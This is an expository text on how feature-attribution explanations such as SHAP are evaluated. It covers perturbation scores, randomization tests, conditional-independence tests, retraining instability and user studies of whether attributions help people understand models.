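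In the worked example, the choice of score determines which explanation comes out best. Suppose the altered copies replace a, b or both with their averages of 1/2, which gives outputs of 3, 4 and 2. An explanation predicts each output by subtracting the shares of the replaced features from 6. If the score adds up the squared errors and counts all three copies equally, the best shares are 2.67 and 1.67. If it also requires a perfect prediction when both features are replaced, the best shares are the Shapley values, 2.5 and 1.5. If the score instead uses only tiny changes to the input, the slopes, 6 and 4, do best.

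Researchers sometimes openly train an explanation method on the score they use to test it. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, describe DiffIG, a method that uses a reward trained on a combined insertion and deletion score, and they test it with the same score. When they switched off the guidance from that reward, DiffIG kept 96 to 99 per cent of its best score, so most of the result did not come from the guidance.

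A circular test can still catch calculation errors, such as a SHAP estimate computed from too few coalitions. Circularity also matters less when someone has a separate reason to care about the change being tested. If the bank wants to know which data-entry mistakes would alter its forecasts most, it can change the entries and measure how the forecasts move. An explanation that predicts those results well has passed a relevant test.

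### Comparing explanations on real records

Unnatural inputs affect the tests as well as the explanations. If b always equals a, no applicant has a = 0 and b = 1, but a test that changes only a from 1 to 0 depends on the model's output for that input.

Smaller changes are more realistic but may not show which features the model uses. Rawal and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 whenever its first feature is above 0 and ignores its second. The data form four clusters, centered on points such as (2, 2) and (−2, 2). At (2, 2), small changes to either feature leave the output at 1, so both features get equally low perturbation scores. Only changes large enough to push the first feature below 0 show that it matters, and those are more likely to produce points where there are no data.

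The proposed test, AXE, uses only real records. It finds the records most similar to the applicant on only the features that an explanation ranks highest, then checks whether the model's predictions for these neighbors match its prediction for the applicant. In the four-cluster example, the model predicts 1 for all neighbors on the first feature, but a mix of 0 and 1 for neighbors on the second. AXE therefore gives a better score to the explanation that ranks the first feature highest.

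To test AXE, Rawal and colleagues used deceptive models like those of Slack and colleagues, which base their decisions on sex or race for real records but on harmless decoy features for artificial ones. Rawal's team wrote one set of explanations that correctly named the protected feature as the most important and other sets that named a decoy. In ten comparisons on credit and criminal-justice data, a score based on perturbing the most important features failed to rate the correct explanations as better in three cases, and one based on perturbing the unimportant features failed in seven. AXE rated the correct explanations as better in all ten, scoring them between 0.96 and 1 and the decoy explanations between 0.68 and 0.77.

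The gap depends on the decoys being poor substitutes for sex or race. If a decoy had been an exact copy of the protected feature, the neighbors and the scores would have been the same. AXE measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, so it can't distinguish 6a from 6b when a and b are always equal. It also uses only the ranking of the attributions, so it can't test the claim that b contributed 1.5.

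### Good by one score, bad by another

Kavak and Wachinger's study shows how much the verdict can depend on the score. They compared 15 explanation methods for image classifiers, many of them versions of integrated gradients, on three data sets and two networks. They used nine scores, of which these are four:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation | Top pixel lies on the object |
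|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 67% |
| Guided Grad-CAM (one network only) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 91% |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 71% |
| Integrated gradients, average of 16 noise baselines | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 85% |

Deletion and insertion scores can disagree even though both use the same ranking. In Kavak and Wachinger's study, the absolute gradient (the size of the slope regardless of its sign) had the worst deletion score but came sixth on insertion among the 13 methods and variants they ran on both networks.

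Guided Grad-CAM was the best at locating the object in the picture, but its attributions did not correlate with the drops in output. Its maps also hardly changed when the researchers changed the class to be explained. It seems to highlight whatever stands out in an image, which looks convincing whether or not the network used it.

The scores did not always conflict. Integrated gradients averaged over random-noise baselines came first on seven of the nine scores, and a black baseline is clearly flawed because it gives black pixels no credit, however much the network relies on them. But the perturbation tests replaced removed pixels with the average color of the training images, which is probably closer to the average of random noise than to black, so some of the advantage may come from that resemblance. Even this method had a faithfulness correlation of only 0.21, so the sizes of its attributions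 weakly predicted the effect of removing pixels.

These results are for integrated gradients, but they are a reason for caution with SHAP too, because someone who tries nine scores and reports the most favorable one has not tested the explanation very rigorously.

### Comparing with an untrained network

The randomization test that Adebayo and colleagues applied to saliency maps in 2018 compares an explanation with what the same method produces when there is nothing learned to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a general statistical test. The paper, accepted for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that apparently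 predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by luck.

Méloux and colleagues argue that explanation methods produce dead salmon too, and that researchers should compare every finding with results from random networks. The analyst chooses a measure of how good an explanation is, such as the correlation between attributions and the effects of real interventions. The analyst then applies the method to the trained network and to B copies with random parameters. The p-value is

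p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

A small p-value means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one.

The experiments used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a piece of information in a network's internal activity. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance. But on no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 20 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions.

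The film-review result undermines the inference from "better than guessing" to "learned in training", but it does not show that BERT had learned nothing about sentiment. The later layers outperformed the random networks by a wider margin than the earlier ones did. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 5 per cent, so a single random network that did as well as the trained one was enough to prevent significance.

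Méloux and colleagues did not run the test on SHAP, where the results would need careful interpretation. A Shapley value calculated for a random network is a correct Shapley value of that network, so it is not a false discovery like the apparent brain activity in the dead salmon. The test becomes useful when someone claims that an attribution shows what a model learned.

Suppose the bank has a linear model with two independent features, and an applicant's income is three standard deviations from the average while her debts are one. Each feature's share is its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average. If the coefficients were random draws from the same bell curve, as in an untrained model (with features measured in standard deviations), income would have the larger share in about 80 per cent of models. "Income mattered most" may be true of the bank's model, but it is weak evidence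 of what the model learned, because most untrained models would give the same ranking for this applicant.

Méloux and colleagues consider comparison with random networks a very weak test. They want researchers to compare an explanation with serious rivals, after specifying the questions it should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and how to measure errors. They call the task identifiable if only one explanation does best. In the earlier example, counting the three altered copies equally makes 2.67 and 1.67 the unique best shares, so the Shapley values are wrong by that standard. If the only question is which feature's removal lowers the output more, shares of 2.5 and 1.5 tie with 3 and 1, and no amount of data can break the tie.

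This is a good answer to the claim that attributions can never be wrong, because it lets two people who agree on the questions find out whose explanation is better. But it does not give a reason to prefer one set of questions over another, and Méloux and colleagues say there is no single correct explanation of a network.

### What SHAP-XRT tests

Each term of a Shapley value can also have a p-value. A term is the change in expected output when a feature j joins a coalition C. *SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) tests the null hypothesis that, given the features in C, the output has the same distribution whether or not j is also known. This is a form of conditional independence.

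The test works as follows for a model whose output lies between 0 and 1:

1. Fix the features in C and feature j at their actual values, draw the remaining features at random from values likely given the fixed ones, and record the output.
2. Fix only the features in C, draw everything else including j, and record the output. Repeat this K times.
3. Add 1 to the number of outputs from step 2 that are at least as high as the one from step 1, and divide by K + 1. The result is the p-value.

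If γ is the term's value in the Shapley calculation, Teneggi and colleagues prove that

expected p-value ≤ 1 − γK/(K + 1).

The formula therefore guarantees a small p-value on average only when the term is close to 1. To guarantee an expected p-value below 0.05, the term must exceed 0.95, which means that learning one feature moves the output almost all the way from 0 to 1. The test is also one-sided, so a feature that sharply lowers the output will not produce a rejection unless the analyst tests 1 minus the model's output.

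The worked example fits this test if one divides its outputs by 6. When b joins a at a = 1, b = 1, the output is 1 with both features known, and either 1 or 1/3 with equal probability when only a is known. The null hypothesis is therefore false, but about half the draws in step 2 also give 1, so the p-value is about 0.5.

The analyst can replace each single output with the average of several draws. With averages of ten, an average from step 2 reaches 1 only if b equals 1 in all ten draws, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. With K = 100, the p-value then falls to about 0.01. Both versions of the test are valid, since each would wrongly reject a true null hypothesis at the 5 per cent level at most 5 per cent of the time. But b has the same effect on the model in both versions, while the p-value depends heavily on how much the analyst samples, so the p-value cannot measure b's importance.

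Teneggi and colleagues also combine the tests for all coalitions into a single test of whether j matters to at least one coalition. With many draws, the expected p-value is at most 2(1 − φ), where φ is j's Shapley value. They illustrate the weakness of this bound with microscope images of blood, in which a network detects cells infected with malaria and each quarter of the image is a feature. When one quarter contained the only infected cell, its Shapley value was close to 1 and every null hypothesis was rejected. When two quarters contained infected cells, each got about 0.5, because either was enough for a positive result. The bound is then 1, which is uninformative because no p-value can exceed 1, even though both quarters clearly mattered.

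The limit would be even less useful to the bank. If income accounted for all 12 percentage points of an applicant's extra risk, its share would be 0.12 and the limit on the p-value would be 1.76, which rules nothing out because no p-value can exceed 1. The bank would have to run the tests, since it could not work out their results from the Shapley value alone.

A rejection would also support weaker conclusions than many users want. Because the draws are conditional, a feature the program does not use can still lead to a rejection if it is correlated with one the program uses. The combined test is valid for any nonnegative coalition weights that sum to 1, so it does not support the particular weights that define the Shapley value. SHAP-XRT does provide a set of claims that could have been false, each about one feature and one coalition.

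### Retraining the model

Even a well-tested attribution may apply only to the model the bank happened to train. *The Attribution Impossibility* considers features that are strongly correlated and otherwise interchangeable, so that equally accurate models can rank them in opposite orders. It proves that no ranking of such features can have all of these properties:

- It is faithful, so it puts the features in the order of their importance in each model.
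- It is stable, so it is the same for every retrained model.
- It is complete, which here means that it always puts one of any two features ahead of the other. (This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of shares adding up.)

A computer has checked the proof. Suppose features a and b are always equal, and one training run produces the model 6a while another produces the model 6b. A complete ranking must put one feature first, say a. A stable ranking must then put a first for both models. But that ranking is unfaithful to 6b, which does not use a.

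The result concerns rankings of features across a whole data set, such as those by average absolute SHAP value. These rankings were unstable in 68 per cent of the 77 public data sets tested. The reversals stop when the features differ enough in their effects on the outcome, but a stronger correlation requires a larger difference.

The paper's remedy is to train many models and average their attributions. In the example, at a = 1, b = 1, the interventional shares are 3 and 0 for one model and 0 and 3 for the other, so each feature averages 1.5 and the average does not rank them. The paper reports that averaging over at least 25 models brought the rate of reversals below 1 per cent.

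An explanation of the program ought to change if retraining replaces 6a with 6b, so instability is not in itself a failure of SHAP, and the paper does not treat it as one. A bank that has used only one model to refuse an applicant owes her an explanation of that model, and an average over 24 others that were not used on her application could mislead her. The average is more suitable if the bank makes a claim about its data or about lending in general, for instance that income predicts default better than the debt-to-income ratio. An auditor who wants to know whether this type of model tends to rely on a stand-in for race also needs more than one training run.

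Stability alone is weak evidence. The saliency maps that resembled edge detectors were very stable because they would have looked much the same for any network.

### Three requirements for a SHAP claim

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose that claims about how a model works should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They take the first requirement from Popper and from Leavitt and Morcos. A claim is reproducible if repeated analyses find the same mechanism, and predictive if it implies what the model will do in conditions nobody has examined yet. They rated four families of methods and found that none clearly met all three requirements, and that attention maps, which show how strongly a language model weights each word, met none of them.

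They did not rate SHAP, but one can apply the same requirements to a typical SHAP claim, such as "income was the main reason for this applicant's high forecast".

The claim is too vague to falsify until the bank adds a prediction, such as the earlier one about replacing each feature with its average. If that prediction fails, the bank has misread the result of the Shapley calculation, though the calculation itself may still be correct.

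The bank can check reproducibility by recalculating the shares with a new sample of coalitions and a different set of reference records. If income drops from first to third, the original ranking was partly noise. Income also has to stay first after retraining only if the claim is about models of this kind, not just this model.

Lee and colleagues use a translation model to show that a result can be reproducible and still have two interpretations. Suppose that in the model's training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, and that one neuron makes the model choose masculine words. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would not. Every rerun on similar data will support both interpretations equally. Only a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job can distinguish them. If feature b always equals feature a in an applicant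 pool, there is the same doubt about which one a model uses.

The predictive requirement is the hardest for SHAP to meet. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem rules out a general guarantee about small changes near the input, so the bank has to state a narrower prediction and test it on applicants it has not yet examined. For example, it might predict that when income has the largest share, replacing income will change the forecast more than replacing any other feature for at least nine in ten applicants. The bank should also test a simpler method, such as picking the feature furthest from its average. If that method predicts as well, SHAP contributed little to the success.

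The bank must also say which applicants the prediction covers, because the same claim can be true for one applicant and false for another. Take the claim that changing a moves the output of 2a + 4ab more than changing b does. It is true at a = 1, b = 1, where changing a lowers the output by 6 and changing b lowers it by 4. It is false at a = 1, b = 0, where changing a lowers the output by 2 and changing b raises it by 4.

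## Whether people learn anything true from attributions

A loan officer can learn nothing, or something false, from an attribution that passes every test run on the model. Some researchers therefore judge explanations by what people can do after reading them. This approach appeals to people worried about falsifiability because it produces claims that could prove false and can be tested without first settling what the correct attribution is. One such claim is that people who see SHAP values predict a model's outputs better than people who don't.

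### Predicting the model's output

The usual task is forward simulation, in which people see an input, often with an explanation, and predict the model's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes this from counterfactual simulation, in which people see an input with its output and explanation and then predict what the model will do when the input changes. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses "counterfactual simulation" to mean choosing a change to the input that would produce a different output, which is what a refused loan applicant wants to do.

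*Explaining prediction models and individual predictions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2014) reported an early success with 122 computer science students. The students studied seven predictions and then made four of their own. In one task, a cricket's chirps per minute depended on temperature, and the table also listed the cricket's length and the humidity, which had no effect. Students made smaller errors when they had Shapley-style contributions, probably because length and humidity had contributions of zero in all seven examples. But the explanations always came in the second half of the session, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The cricket model also had no interactions, so any weighting of the feature orders would have given the same contributions.

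In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested 335 people online on three data sets with five features each. Some participants never saw an explanation. Others trained with bar charts of SHAP or LIME attributions, depending on the data set, and took the test both with and without the charts. When they had the charts, they predicted the model's output significantly better than people who had no explanations.

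That result is weaker evidence than it seems. Rawshan and colleagues had first asked 20 students to think aloud, and all those who saw signed attributions roughly added up the bars and chose the side with the larger total. The larger group's answers were consistent with the same strategy. This strategy works with SHAP because of the efficiency axiom, which lets a reader recover the output without knowing how the model works. Any other attribution rule that satisfies the axiom, however arbitrary, would reveal the output just as well.

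The test without charts is more informative. People who had trained with attributions generally still did better than people who had never seen any, so they had apparently learned something about the model. But they had made two predictions for each training example, one before seeing the chart and one after, while the comparison group made only one, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra practice.

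### Making explanations wrong on purpose

In the March 2026 experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 200 participants looked at lines of 200 points each. The researchers generated each line as a random walk, then added either a peak or a valley, 30 points long, at a random place. A simulated AI put lines with an added peak in Class A and lines with an added valley in Class B. The random walks already had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants could not easily tell by eye which one determined the class.

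A heatmap, drawn to look like a feature attribution, highlighted part of the line. It showed where to look but not whether the answer was A or B. The researchers had invented the data and the classifier, so they knew the correct location and could make the explanation wrong by a chosen amount. They slid the highlighted region sideways until it overlapped the true one by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Each participant saw only one level of correctness, practiced on 20 lines with feedback and then classified 20 more without it. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

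| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55 per cent correctness than at 100 per cent. The comparison between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive, since the data fit both no loss and a loss of almost 15 percentage points. Between 70 and 55 per cent, the researchers could rule out a loss of 10 points or more. A method that improved from 55 to 70 per cent correctness would look much better on a benchmark but would have helped these readers little.

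The averages do not show how widely participants' scores varied. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test lines right, while many of the others did little better than guessing. At the two lowest levels of heatmap correctness, nobody scored above 75 per cent. Predicting the AI well did not always mean knowing its rule. Of the 23 high scorers, 12 named the right pattern, nine described a wrong one and two named none.

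Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. When the heatmaps were fully correct, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the heatmaps were 70 per cent correct, 40 per cent still agreed, and at 55 per cent correct, 37 per cent did, although their predictions were close to chance in both cases. Ratings of the explanations were related to accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and even then not strongly.

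The experiment shows that computed correctness can affect readers' understanding, but equal increases in the correctness score don't always improve understanding by the same amount. It had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether a bad heatmap is worse than none. It also tested the location of a highlighted region, whereas the dispute over Shapley values is largely about the size of the share each feature receives.

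### Placebo explanations

People might do better with an explanation simply because it makes them look harder at the problem. A placebo explanation, which looks like a real one but contains no information about the model, controls for this.

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) ran an experiment with 796 people. Participants compared explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and chose the model they thought would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The researchers tested both on New York listings, where the New York model did better. The explanations were bar charts of SHAP values, ridge or lasso regression weights, or random numbers.

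| Explanation | Correct choices, 19 features | Correct choices, eight more features |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

SHAP's 69.5 per cent is almost 20 points better than guessing but only 9 points better than the placebo. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people who saw random numbers chose the model with the lower displayed error, although the instructions warned against relying on it. That strategy would have been right in six of the ten comparisons with the extra features and five of the ten without them. With 19 features, SHAP beat the placebo by only 3 points.

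Dinu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only whether novices could use a ranked list of features to pick the more accurate model. This was not forward simulation, because nobody had to predict an output.

A placebo explanation can also use obviously irrelevant features. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes an experiment with professional fraud analysts that included one condition with randomly chosen features and another with irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an IP address. Comparing these conditions with SHAP can help separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of showing any explanation.

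*MorphoSHAP* (2026) introduces a SHAP-based method for images and reports a test with 43 people that it calls forward simulation. Participants saw only the parts of a picture that the explanation had kept, and they named the object correctly 89.7 per cent of the time. But they were identifying the object, not predicting the network's output, and adding a placebo control would not fix that. If a network recognized cabbage butterflies by the leaf, an explanation that wrongly highlighted the insect would still score very well on this test.

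### Confidence without accuracy

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied data scientists, who should be among the best readers of SHAP charts. The researchers planted problems in a data set on incomes, for example by changing the recorded age of some high earners to 38. Eleven data scientists explored a model of the data using either SHAP or charts of a generalized additive model (GAM). On average, they noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant admitted not fully understanding SHAP values but reasoned that such a popular tool must show them for a reason.

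Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. For about half of the participants, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so the content of the charts had some effect. But they were not significantly less confident in the explanations or less willing to deploy the model. One person who saw a rearranged SHAP chart explained why it made "actual sense" that the model predicted a high income.

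Few participants in the survey could accurately describe what the charts showed. People with GAM charts answered more questions correctly than people with SHAP charts. But the two groups saw different models as well as different displays, so this doesn't show that Shapley values themselves are harder to understand.

A newer experiment, reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), used the same display to compare eight versions of Shapley values that differed in how they filled in absent features. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 decisions about whether cases were risky. No version detectably improved their accuracy, but several made them more confident. Compared with no explanation, conditional values raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58 per cent. Interventional values raised them by 11 per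 cent, which was not statistically significant.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that such explanations could make analysts rely too much on a model. The warning is reasonable, but the study does not show that SHAP has no effect on accuracy. For conditional values, the margin of error includes anything from a fall of about a third in the odds of a correct decision to a rise of about two fifths.

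They also found that scores from tests run on the model, including deletion scores, did not predict which explanations people would find clear or feel confident about. This is a good reason to ask people directly instead of relying on those scores. The scores may still measure faithfulness, because a faithful explanation of a confusing model might well leave readers less confident.

Asking people whether an explanation helped is not much better. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose drug doses for simulated patients. Adding a simple feature-importance explanation to the AI's advice did not make the advice more influential, and doctors' reports of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations had influenced them. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular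 professionals preferred SHAP to two other kinds of explanation, partly because its bar charts are familiar and quick to read. This preference is a good reason to offer them SHAP, but it isn't evidence that they learned anything true from it.

An explanation can lower trust in a model by revealing its flaws. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, ran studies with 818 non-experts, who used charts from SHAP and four other tools to examine models that approved or refused loans. When the models were biased, people who understood them better trusted them less, largely because they had noticed the bias. Judging the charts by how much people trusted the models would therefore have favored charts that obscured the bias.

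### When a null result counts against the method

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested whether SHAP helps people judge if a model's positive prediction is right. In the first experiment, 102 students judged predictions that someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They were right 59 per cent of the time without SHAP and 61 per cent with it. A further test ruled out a difference of 5 percentage points or more in either direction, which is much stronger evidence than failing to find a difference. However, the students saw each case first without SHAP and then with it, and some may have stuck to their first answer.

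The second experiment, with 57 people and a model of students' grades, also found no significant difference. But its estimate was so imprecise that SHAP could have halved the odds of a correct answer or multiplied them by 2.6. Only the first experiment is good evidence that SHAP made little difference.

Even that result counts against only one use of SHAP, which is helping people decide whether a prediction is true. An attribution describes how the model reached its prediction, and someone could understand the model perfectly and still not know what a stranger earns. Some readers did pay attention to the charts. In the second experiment, 11 of 29 people who saw a large SHAP value for a student's absences mentioned the absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of 20 who saw no SHAP values.

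Asking what a perfect reader could have done with the same information helps to decide whether a failure is due to the method or its presentation. In the heatmap experiment, someone who knew the rule and had a fully correct heatmap could have classified most of the lines. The 28 people who scored below 80 per cent therefore probably needed better instructions, more practice or a clearer display.

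If people see only a feature's interventional share and can't predict how a small change in the feature would move the output, a better chart won't help them, and their failure counts against using the method for that purpose. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that even a perfect reader has no guarantee of doing better than guessing at this task if the class of possible models is rich enough.

If a perfect reader could succeed using the attributions, researchers can present the same numbers differently and test whether people do better. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), experts skipped the detailed attributions and looked for the recommendation, and a reviewer with no background in SHAP found the section on SHAP values unclear. The designers removed the raw values, put a one-sentence recommendation first and replaced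 technical units with percentages. The new version may well be more useful to people running machinery. But if they make better decisions with it, the reason may be the recommendation, which could be good advice regardless of how the attributions were calculated.

A successful experiment supports Shapley's way of dividing credit among features only if it also tests another way. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues varied how absent features were filled in, but weighted all feature orders equally throughout. A bank could give one group of loan officers Shapley shares, a second group shares based on unequal weights for the feature orders, and a third group a placebo. It could then take the charts away, so that nobody could add up the bars, and ask all the officers to predict the model's forecasts for new applicants.
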